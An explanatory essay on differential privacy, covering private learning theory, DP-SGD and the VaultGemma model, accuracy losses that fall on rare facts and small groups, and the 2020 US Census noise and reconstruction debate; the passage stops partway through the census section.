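Thresholds are only one class of rules. A game that has nothing to do with privacy helps show which classes a private algorithm can learn. *Online Learning*, a set of course notes (Sutherland and Hu, 2025), describes the game, which has two players, Learner and Nature. In each round, Nature names a point, Learner predicts its label, and Nature then announces the correct label. Nature may choose the labels during the game, as long as at least one rule in the class fits all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the most mistakes that Nature can force, however well Learner plays.

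For thresholds on a continuous scale, Nature can force infinitely many mistakes. It names the midpoint between the highest reading it has called healthy and the lowest it has called ill, waits for Learner's prediction, and announces the opposite. Some cut-off always fits these answers, so the game can continue indefinitely. If there are only 1,023 possible readings, there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. Each mistake halves the number that remain, so Nature can force only 10 mistakes.

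Infinite classes can have a small Littlestone dimension. Suppose the correct rule is a line in the plane, and each point is labeled by whether it lies on the line. Learner can say "no" to every point until it has been wrong about two different ones. Those two points determine the line, so Learner makes no more mistakes. The dimension is 2, even though there are infinitely many lines.

A class with a high Littlestone dimension is harder to learn privately because it contains a large copy of the threshold problem. If the dimension is D, a result from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, guarantees a copy with about log D readings. Alon and colleagues conclude that privately learning the class takes at least on the order of log\* D examples, so private learning is impossible if D is infinite.

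*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2020) proved the converse, that every class with finite Littlestone dimension can be learned with approximate differential privacy. The proof uses a good player of the mistake game to build a learner that often arrives at the same rule from different samples. If a player that never makes more than D mistakes makes all D on a random sample, it must have found the correct rule, because otherwise another example could force a further mistake. If it usually makes fewer, the learner trains it on two samples and compares the two rules. If the rules are usually the same, the output is stable. If they disagree about some point, one of them is wrong there, and adding that point to its examples forces another mistake. This can happen at most D times, so some rule must eventually recur.

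A private learner can then run this procedure on many separate groups of patients, count how often each rule comes up, add noise to the counts and publish the rule that then has the highest count. Each patient belongs to only one group, so one patient's data can change only one group's rule.

The recurring rule might be very rare, so this construction needs a vast number of examples, roughly 2^(2^D). For D = 10 that is a number with 309 digits. Later researchers reduced the requirement to about D^6 and then D^5, which are 1,000,000 and 100,000 for D = 10. In October 2026, Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, brought it down to D log D, or about 33. (All these figures leave out constants, and the middle two leave out logarithmic factors as well.)

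Moran and Yan built on the exponential mechanism, a standard technique that scores each candidate rule by the number of examples it labels correctly and picks it with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. One patient can change each score by at most one, so the choice is private if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the data. For an infinite class, though, the learner has to build the list from the data, and a candidate may appear on it only because of one patient. Moran and Yan's method adds a bonus to the scores of simpler candidates. Whenever a candidate depends on a single patient, a simpler one fits the remaining data just as well, so the bonus makes the dependent candidate very unlikely to be chosen. The small δ in the privacy guarantee allows for the remaining chance that it is.

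No bound that depends only on D can be much better than D log D, because some classes need about D examples even without privacy. But for other classes, D log D is far too high. Thresholds on a scale of 2^65536 readings have a Littlestone dimension of D = 65,536, so D log D is about a million, while the number of examples the best algorithm for thresholds needs is a small multiple of 5.

Without privacy, the number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can call a low reading ill and a higher one healthy. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Invited Open Problem*, point out that every class is finite in any realistic model of computation, so private learning is always possible in practice and the open question is how much more data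 it needs. The amount needed may never exceed some polynomial in the VC dimension and log\* D, but nobody has proved or refuted this. If the bound holds, privacy would require little extra data for almost any practical class.

*New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, October 2026) shows that the VC and Littlestone dimensions don't exactly determine how many examples private learning needs. It gives pairs of classes that match in both dimensions but need different numbers of examples under privacy. The difference arises when a class combines independent parts. Suppose the clinic measures 1,000 substances in the blood, and a patient is healthy if each is within its own normal range. The earlier lower bound added the number of substances to log\* N, giving about 1,005. The new bound multiplies the two, giving about 5,000, and a known algorithm nearly achieves this.

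Their proof builds a hard learning problem into each measurement. Replacing one patient changes the data for only one of these problems, so an algorithm that is private overall is also private for each problem. If it has too few examples of a problem, it must get a fixed share of them wrong, and the mistakes add up across all 1,000 problems. The effect of privacy can therefore be negligible for one cut-off but noticeable in a rule with many parts.

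Alon and colleagues' proof requires δ to be below roughly 1/m² for m examples, which left open whether a slightly larger δ might make thresholds easier to learn. Dharangutte and Sanyal also improve on this by proving the same bound for any δ up to a small constant divided by m, which covers every value of δ that the usual advice allows.

### Where privacy is nearly free

Many statistical problems require choosing d numbers, called parameters, that minimise the average loss across a population. In linear regression, the parameters are the weights on each variable and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. If the loss is convex, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped with no separate dips to get stuck in, the problem is called stochastic convex optimisation. The analyst sees only a random sample of n people, so the chosen parameters will have a somewhat higher average loss than the best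 possible ones. This difference is called the excess loss.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, found that the lowest excess loss any private method can guarantee is of order

1/√n + √d/(εn).

The first term is the sampling error, which analysts face even without privacy. The second is the cost of privacy.

With a million people and ε = 1, the sampling error is 0.001. For a model with 1,000 parameters, the privacy term is √1,000 divided by 1,000,000, or about 0.00003, which is 3% of the sampling error. Few analysts would notice it. The two terms are equal at a million parameters. At a billion parameters, the privacy term is about 0.03, or 30 times the sampling error.

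These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula leaves out constants that depend on the problem and a factor of √log(1/δ) in the privacy term, which is about 5 if δ is one in a trillion. With that factor included, the privacy term is about 17% of the sampling error for 1,000 parameters, and the two are equal at roughly 36,000 parameters instead of a million.

More data reduces both the sampling error and the error added by privacy, but it reduces the privacy error faster. Quadrupling the number of people halves the sampling error and divides the privacy error by four. A large organisation with data on many people may therefore lose almost no accuracy when it trains a modest model privately, while a small one with less data loses a noticeable amount on the same model.

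Until 2019, privacy seemed to add much more to the loss. With a million people and a million parameters, the best guarantee for a private method was an excess loss of at most about 0.03. Bassily and colleagues lowered this bound to about 0.002. Their method updates the parameters in small steps, each computed from a random batch of people's data with Gaussian noise added. Earlier work had shown that such methods could fit the sample well. Bassily and colleagues added a tighter bound on how much worse the parameters could do on the population than on the sample, using the fact that no single person has much influence on them.

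The result depends on the analyst's goal. If the goal is to fit the million people in the sample as closely as possible, there is no sampling error to mask the error that privacy adds. A non-private method can find the exact minimum, whereas a private one must have an excess loss of order √d/(εn), however large n is. The result also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

### Generating a language and identifying it

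Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, study two tasks that seem closely related but that privacy affects very differently. In their model, a language is a set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all even numbers. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every string must eventually appear.

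In the identification task, which dates from the 1960s, the algorithm guesses after each string which language the adversary has picked. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. In the generation task, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, the algorithm instead produces a string after each one it receives. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the language and hasn't appeared before. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

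Mehrotra and colleagues require pure differential privacy for the algorithm's whole sequence of outputs and treat each string in the input as one person's data.

Suppose there are only two possible languages, the even numbers and all the whole numbers. Without privacy, an algorithm can easily identify the right one by guessing "even numbers" until it sees an odd number, then switching to "all whole numbers" for good. A private algorithm can't do this, because a single odd number is allowed to have only a slight effect on what it does.

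Waiting for more odd numbers doesn't help the algorithm, because the adversary can wait too. The adversary starts by listing only even numbers. If the algorithm can identify the even numbers, its chance of giving any other answer must fall towards zero as the list grows. Slipping in k odd numbers can raise that chance by a factor of at most e^(kε). So after each odd number, the adversary goes back to even numbers until the algorithm is again almost certain to answer "even numbers", then reveals the next odd one. Every whole number eventually appears, but the algorithm keeps giving the wrong answer for ever.

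The same argument works whenever two languages share infinitely many strings and one has only finitely many that the other lacks. Many collections contain such a pair, so private identification is often impossible where ordinary identification is easy.

Generation avoids the problem because the algorithm doesn't have to choose between the two languages. It can go on producing new even numbers, which are correct in either case. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that private generation is possible for every countable collection of languages, which is also what Kleinberg and Mullainathan had proved without privacy. (This is partly because the task is undemanding. An algorithm that only ever produces even numbers succeeds even if the language contains all the whole numbers.)

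Privacy can still make generation much slower. Suppose an adversary picks one of k languages and presents its strings in any order, and we want a number of examples that is always enough. For some collections of languages, one example is enough without privacy, because a single string can rule out many languages at once. A private algorithm can't rely on any single string, and needs on the order of k/ε examples. With 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000.

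Identification is impossible here because the adversary chooses the order of the strings. If the strings are independent random draws from a fixed distribution that covers the whole language, odd numbers keep turning up at a steady rate. The algorithm can then base its answer on hundreds of them, so no single one matters much. Mehrotra and colleagues show that, in this setting, exactly the same collections can be identified with privacy as without it.

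### Privacy as protection against overfitting

Limiting each person's influence can also make conclusions more reliable. Suppose a study has 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease, and 10,000 genetic markers unrelated to it. Each marker is present in half the population. By chance, almost every marker will be slightly more common among either the ill patients or the healthy ones. A researcher notes which group has each marker more often, then predicts disease by a majority vote across all 10,000 markers.

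On average, a marker's vote is right for about 51.3% of the patients in the study. With 10,000 votes, this small advantage makes the majority right for about 99% of those patients. For new patients, the majority is right half the time, because the markers carry no information. The researcher has overfitted, meaning the rule describes chance patterns in this sample rather than the population. Fingerprinting attacks exploit the same effect.

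The usual safeguards assume that researchers choose their questions before they see the data. In practice, they look at the first results and then ask new questions of the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that techniques from differential privacy can accurately answer a number of questions exponential in the sample size, even when each question may depend on the earlier answers.

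A short argument shows why privacy helps. Let a private procedure learn a diagnostic rule from a random sample that includes Ann, and let Bob be another random member of the population. If we put Bob in the sample instead of Ann, the procedure is almost as likely to produce any given rule. So the chance that the rule is wrong about somebody outside the sample can't be much higher than the chance that it is wrong about somebody inside it. On average over samples,

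error on new people ≤ e^ε × error on the sample + δ.

At ε = 0.1, a private rule that misclassifies 10% of the sample misclassifies at most roughly 11% of new people. The researcher's markers are wrong for 50% of new people, so any private way of combining them must misclassify at least 45% of the sample on average and can't produce a misleading accuracy of 99%.

*Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Alon, Beimel and colleagues, 2020) shows how to convert any private learner that needs perfectly labelled examples into one that copes with wrong labels. The conversion relies on privacy to guarantee that a rule that does well on the sample also does well on the population.

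A researcher could avoid overfitting without differential privacy by using fresh data for each question. But if a sample of a million people is split among 10,000 questions, each question gets only 100 people, and an estimated percentage will typically be off by about five points. Reusing the whole sample for every question, with carefully chosen noise, can be much more accurate.

A private method can therefore do better than exact answers on a long series of such questions. Requiring privacy still can't raise the best achievable accuracy, since anyone may use the same noisy method without the requirement. The advantage also depends on reusing the data. For a single question chosen in advance, the exact average is more accurate than the same average with noise.

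## What do privately trained models lose, and on whose data?

Bassily and colleagues' proof that privacy can require almost no loss of accuracy doesn't cover neural networks. No similar proof shows how much accuracy a private language model must lose, so most of the evidence comes from training private models and comparing them with ordinary ones. The losses are often large and fall mainly on rare facts and on people whose data is hard to predict.

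### How DP-SGD works

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient for each example in a batch of training data. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how the error on that example would change if that parameter changed slightly. Ordinary training averages the gradients and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the average error.

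An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and so a large effect on the model. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, limits this effect. Each step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient of each example separately.
2. Clip it. Think of the gradient as an arrow. If it is longer than a fixed bound, say 1, shrink it to length 1 without changing its direction. An arrow of length 50 shrinks fiftyfold, while one of length 0.6 stays as it is.
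3. Average the clipped gradients over the batch.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every number in the average, and use the result to update the parameters.

After clipping, one example can change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, so a fixed amount of noise can hide its contribution, much as Laplace noise hides one patient in a clinic's count. The privacy loss accumulates over the training steps, though more slowly if each example appears in only a few batches. The guarantee also covers the finished model.

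The noise does less damage in a larger batch. VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, is a good example. If we take the clipping bound as 1, its developers at Google added noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 to each of the billion numbers in the summed gradient, according to their technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). By Pythagoras's theorem, the noise is then an arrow about 19,400 long. An average batch had 518,000 examples, and dividing by that number reduces the noise to about 0.04. The average of the clipped gradients can be up to 1 long, so the noise doesn't overwhelm it. With a batch of 1,000 examples, the same noise would have been 19 long. (A smaller batch needs less noise for the same ε, because training uses each example less often, but the saving is nowhere near large enough to compensate.)

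The length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the limit that clipping puts on the gradient's length stays the same. This is one reason large models are harder to train privately.

### Buying back accuracy

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much accuracy developers can recover with more computation. The researchers trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels and in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used the results to estimate the lowest error a developer could reach with a given amount of computation, data and privacy.

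A developer who doesn't need privacy usually trains on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio for private training is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 when ε is between 1 and 10. The best private model is therefore much smaller than the best ordinary one, with about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion when each is trained with 10^22 arithmetic operations.

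More computation helps only up to a point. It allows larger batches, but if the dataset stays the same size, larger batches use each person's data more often and therefore need more noise. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the benefit nearly stops at about 10^20 operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To improve the model much further, the developer needs data from more people or a larger ε. Some of the loss therefore can't be recovered with any amount of extra training computation.

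Poorly chosen training settings can make the loss look much worse than it needs to be. McKenna and colleagues compared several ways of using 10^19 operations to train on data from 10 million people. A design close to what the non-private rules recommend, with 335 million parameters and batches of about 1,300, did very badly at most privacy levels. Well-chosen settings matched the best of the standard designs with a fifth of the computation, and in some cases the saving was more than a hundredfold. Someone who simply added DP-SGD to an existing training recipe would have measured a loss that was mostly avoidable.

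Weakening the privacy guarantee may recover less than expected. At ε = 1,000, the guarantee gives no meaningful protection against an attacker who wants to know whether a person's data was used. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters was still closer to the best ratio at ε = 1 than to the one without noise.

### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of these scaling laws to design VaultGemma, and the laws predicted its final training error to within 1%. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens in its training data. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether a particular sequence was in the data can use the model to become at most about 88% confident.

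The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person. Training can include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. Someone whose details appear in seven sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 14, which gives almost no formal protection. Protecting sequences is also much easier than protecting people, because the 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences, but far fewer people wrote them. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model optimally while protecting individuals could require data from a billion people and a generous ε of about 10.

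To test for memorisation, VaultGemma's developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% changed. It never did, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

Its scores were much lower than those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
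|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Random guessing scores about 33% on SIQA, which has three options per question, and 25% on HellaSwag, which has four. VaultGemma therefore keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing on SIQA, but only about 39% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, where guessing scores almost nothing, it keeps 28%. The developers compare its overall performance with that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

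These differences reflect more than the effect of private training. VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe, so some of Gemma 3's lead must come from improvements unrelated to privacy. VaultGemma was also trained on short sequences to make room for large batches. A fairer test would be to train the same model twice, with and without DP-SGD, and tune each version separately.

In another respect, the comparison understates the loss, because it matches the models on size and ignores the computation used to train them. VaultGemma's 100,000 steps processed about 53 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could have used that computation to train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, the noise also makes training less stable, with a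 greater risk of sudden jumps in error.

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model trained privately from the start. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) used it as its example of a privately pretrained model. Developers have privately fine-tuned larger models, which means training an existing model on new data. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has done this with models of several billion parameters.

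### Missing facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science and 124 on AI written after the model's original training data ended. They then gave the model an article's title and asked it to write the text. Another language model split the output into claims and checked each one against the real article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

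| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

The differences of two to six points look small, but ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores by only four or five points in the first place. At ε = 16, the private model gained 0.9 points on the AI articles instead of 4.8, and 1.5 on the science articles instead of 4.0. It therefore lost most of what there was to learn from the new data. (The difference between ε = 16 and no privacy on the AI articles was not statistically significant.)

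Five computer science students also checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. For the topics where both models had scored well, the students found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Their ratings often differed from the automatic ones, but the ordinary model scored higher on both. Private fine-tuning didn't significantly damage the model's existing knowledge of older Wikipedia topics.

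VaultGemma scored 39.5 on the science articles, compared with 50.4 for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3 for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma was probably trained on the articles themselves, yet it was only about as accurate as GPT-2, which scored 39.1 and came out in 2019, before the articles were written.

These private models filled gaps in what they had learned with errors rather than leaving the missing information out. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, so wrong names and dates are more likely to appear. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, can miss this. It measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better, but the private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one while getting more facts wrong.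 The scaling laws predict a closely related measure, so a model that does well by them may still be a poor source of facts.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts about the capitals of fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them in 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even the facts repeated that often. A version of GPT-2 that started from random parameters, as in pretraining, needed even more repetition.

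These thresholds depend on the batch size and the rest of the training data, so they don't apply directly to larger models. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and can still answer 11% of trivia questions. But the result follows from the definition of differential privacy, under which a model isn't supposed to learn a fact that appears in only one record, whether that fact is a patient's diagnosis or the release date of a piece of software.

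### Why rare cases require memorisation

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that learning less about rare cases can matter a great deal, even if each one hardly ever comes up again, because there may be so many of them.

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients and wants to predict which of two treatments will work for a new patient. The patients fall into many types, and knowing what works for one type doesn't help predict what works for another. Some types are common, but 2,000 types appear only once in the records and another 700 appear twice.

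We estimate that about 14% of new patients will belong to a type that the hospital has seen only once. We get this estimate by setting aside one of the 10,000 existing patients at random and treating her as new. The remaining records contain her type exactly once if it originally appeared twice, which is true of 1,400 patients.

A learner that memorises what worked for each patient can treat this 14% correctly. A learner that ignores individual cases has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which adds 7 percentage points to its overall error. If both outcomes are equally likely, a private learner faces the same limits as an attacker who starts at even odds, and can be right about these patients at most 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. Its overall error is therefore higher than the memorising learner's by at least 3.8 points at ε = 1 and 6.6 points at ε = 0.1.

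This limit applies to every private learner, not just DP-SGD. It also explains why a learner should memorise a case that might be a meaningless oddity. Nobody can tell from a single record whether that type of case will never appear again or will turn up once in every 10,000 patients.

The argument depends on rare types having nothing in common with other types. If a rare disease responds to treatment much as a common one does, a private learner can learn how to treat the rare disease from data on the common one. More data can also help, because a type that appeared once in 10,000 records will appear about ten times in 100,000, although even rarer types will then start to appear.

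Feldman's argument is about memorising the right answer for a rare case, which doesn't require reproducing a whole passage. Newer Gemma models reproduce less of their training text than older ones, so at least some memorisation is unnecessary for good performance. VaultGemma's low trivia score fits Feldman's account better than its low HellaSwag score does, because HellaSwag tests choosing a sensible continuation, which depends less on isolated facts.

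### Who loses accuracy

If private models learn less from rare cases, people in small groups may lose more accuracy than others. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports this pattern in several tasks. In one, a model learned to classify faces by gender from 29,500 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and DP-SGD reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. In another, a model learned to classify tweets as positive or negative from 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and it lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets.

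To find out why, they used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 while leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained without differential privacy recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. One trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.2 recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

Clipping and noise cause this only in combination, since the model recognised 93% of the 8s with either one alone. Each batch of 256 images contains about 28 twos and only two or three 8s. Without clipping, the 8s can make up for their small number because the model often gets them wrong, which makes their gradients long. Clipping limits every gradient to a length of at most 1, so the 2s can together push the model by up to 28 in the direction that helps it recognise them, while the 8s can push by only two or three. The noise in any one direction is typically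 about 0.8, which hardly affects the 2s but can hide much of what the 8s contribute.

During private training, the average gradient of the 8s was still about 110 after 60 passes through the data, compared with 11 for common digits. The model was making large errors on the 8s, but clipping and noise kept it from correcting them. Training longer used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap.

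In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the experiment at ε = 6.55. Accuracy fell from 99% to 92% on the 2s and from 93% to 25% on the 8s. Both teams found a much larger loss for the 8s, but at almost the same ε and with the same number of images, the first team's private model recognised 77% of them and Xu, Du and Wu's recognised 25%. A difference that large must come from how the teams trained their models. The unavoidable loss at this level of privacy can't be more than the smaller of the two losses.

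Small groups don't always lose the most. Xu and colleagues also predicted people's incomes from two sets of census data. In Adult, a US dataset with about twice as many men as women, private training reduced accuracy by 7.4 points for men and 2.8 for women. In a Dutch dataset with almost equal numbers of men and women, it reduced accuracy by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women. The Dutch model was more accurate for men when trained without DP-SGD and more accurate for women when trained with it.

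In all three datasets, the group with the longer gradients lost more accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain this by looking at how far a group's average gradient in one batch can move from its true value. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with Laplace noise, the expected error is at most

C/(εb) + the average amount by which the group's gradients exceed C,

where C is the clipping bound and b is the number of people from the group in the batch. The first term comes from the noise and is larger for small groups. The second comes from clipping and is larger for groups that the model finds hard to predict, whatever their size. The 8s did badly on both. The men in the census data were numerous but had long gradients, so clipping removed more of their influence.

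The groups for which a privately trained model is least accurate also tend to get the weakest privacy protection. The usual calculation of ε assumes that every example has a gradient as long as the clipping bound. Many examples have much shorter gradients, so training reveals less about them than the official ε suggests. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate ε for each example from the gradients in the actual training run. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the average ε was 44.2% higher for the category with the lowest accuracy than for the one with the highest. In a gender classifier trained on faces, it was 35.1% higher for the race with the lowest accuracy than for the one with the highest. The official guarantee still covers everyone, but groups differ in how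 much protection they get beyond it.

### Making the losses more equal

A developer who doesn't need privacy can help a small group by showing the model its examples more often. With DP-SGD, this repetition gives each person in the group more influence, so protecting them requires more noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches reduced the gap between the 8s and the 2s but also raised ε.

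Xu and colleagues' solution gives each group its own clipping bound. The training program counts how many of each group's gradients exceed a starting bound, adds noise to the counts for privacy, and raises the bound more for groups whose gradients exceed it more often. Suppose half of all gradients exceed the starting bound. The method then triples the bound for a group whose gradients all exceed it, and multiplies the bound by 1.8 for a group where 40% do. The second group's contributions are then smaller relative to the noise, so its members get stronger privacy, with an ε about 60% of the first group's.

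Xu and colleagues report that this method equalises the loss of accuracy while keeping the models useful. But the developer has to know which group each person belongs to. The noise also has to be set according to the highest bound, so some of one group's improvement may come at the expense of the others.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit on how little noise DP-SGD can use. Suppose an attacker sees every noisy update during one pass through the data, and Ann's example is in exactly one of the M batches. If we measure everything in units of the noise, her example can shift one update by 1/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier (0.614 for VaultGemma). The attacker doesn't know which update to look at. But even without Ann, the largest of M random noise values is usually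 around √(2 ln M), which is about 4.1 for 5,000 updates. If her shift is larger than that, her update tends to stand out. To hide her, the developer needs

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or about 0.24 for 5,000 updates. Otherwise ε must be at least about 1, even after a single pass through the data. More data hardly changes the threshold, which is still 0.17 for 23 million updates.

Ertan and van Dijk then trained models with exactly this much noise. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and ten passes through the data, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 40.4%, and ε was still above 100. With batches of 512, it fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%. They chose most of the training settings for the non-private model and reused them for the private one, so better tuning might reduce the drop in accuracy.

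The proof sets a minimum amount of noise but not a minimum loss of accuracy, because a larger batch can dilute the noise. VaultGemma used more than twice that minimum, but its large batches kept the noise small compared with the gradient. The proof also covers only DP-SGD, and it assumes the attacker sees every update, whereas someone who downloads a finished model sees only the end result. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this assumption about the attacker, not to the algorithm. A different algorithm, or an analysis that accounted for what the attacker can't see, might need less noise.

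Public data can reduce the loss without changing DP-SGD. A model that has already learned most of what it needs from data that requires no protection has less to learn from the sensitive data. The choice of public data matters, and Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, found a way to choose it privately. They use part of the sensitive data to decide how much weight to give each public dataset, pretrain a model on the weighted mixture, and then fine-tune it privately on the rest of the sensitive data. Because the two parts contain different records, the privacy losses from weighting and fine-tuning are not added together.

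Compared with giving every public dataset equal weight, this method raised the average score for distinguishing chest X-ray patients with a disease from those without it by up to 0.037, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The improvement for one condition, an enlarged heart, was 22.8% at ε = 1. For a language model fine-tuned on Enron emails, the method reduced perplexity by up to 16%. The fine-tuning used fewer sensitive records than the standard method, but the better choice of public data more than made up for having fewer records.

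Public data can also weaken Feldman's argument, since a type of patient who appears once in a hospital's records may appear many times in public records. But it doesn't guarantee that every group loses the same amount of accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifier was pretrained on a large public image collection and still lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones.

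"Public" data may also contain personal information. VaultGemma's developers point out that a model can memorise this information in pretraining, and that later private fine-tuning does not remove it. Some of the accuracy that developers recover by pretraining on web text therefore comes from leaving the people in that text unprotected.

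## Why did the privacy noise in the 2020 US Census weigh most on small populations?

The 2020 census was the first US census to use differential privacy. The Census Bureau added random noise to most counts below the state level, which reduced accuracy proportionally more for small places and small ethnic groups. This is partly because hiding one person mathematically requires as much noise in a village as in a city. The rest comes from the Bureau's choices about how much noise to use, where to put it and how to clean up the results. In June 2026 the government banned noise from new census publications, so the Bureau now has to protect people by publishing less detail.

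### Why the Bureau changed its method

Title 13 of the US Code makes it a crime for the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a particular person's answers. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied heavily on swapping the records of similar households in nearby places. The only Korean family on a block might therefore appear in the figures for a different neighbourhood.

In 2017 the Bureau decided that its older methods could not protect the next census from known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). The main worry was that an attacker could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows a girl of 9, a woman of 41 and a man of 43. Another shows one Asian male and two white females. Only one set of records fits both tables, and in it the man is Asian.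 If a commercial database lists a man of 43 by name at an address on that block, the attacker can link his name to his race.

The Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables. It reconstructed a record for every person in the country and linked the records to commercial data. More than 52 million people could be reidentified, according to *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), an article from CCF, a health policy centre at Georgetown University. That is about 17% of the 2010 population.

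In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. They simulated an attacker who simply guesses people's ages and sexes, and found that chance would produce most of the matches the Bureau had reported. Race is often easy to guess too. On a block where everyone is white, an attacker who guesses "white" is always right without learning anything secret.

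John Abowd, who was the Bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues answered the objection about chance in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They looked at people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one on their block, so an attacker who guessed the most common answer would be wrong every time. On blocks where an attacker could verify that the reconstruction was perfect, the researchers inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. This is a good answer, although it concerns far fewer people than the original 52 million. The people most clearly at risk were those who differed from their neighbours, and counts of such people are also the hardest to publish accurately.

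### How the TopDown algorithm works

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that replaced swapping. It divides the country into states, counties, tracts (areas of about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. At each level, the algorithm counts people by combinations of characteristics, such as Hispanic adults who reported being both Black and white, and adds whole-number Gaussian noise to each count.

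The first 2020 Census product to use the privacy noise was the redistricting file, which states use to draw electoral districts. The file divides the people on each block by 63 racial categories, by whether they are adults or children, and by whether they are Hispanic. This gives 63 × 2 × 2 = 252 combinations per block, and most blocks have no residents in nearly all of them.

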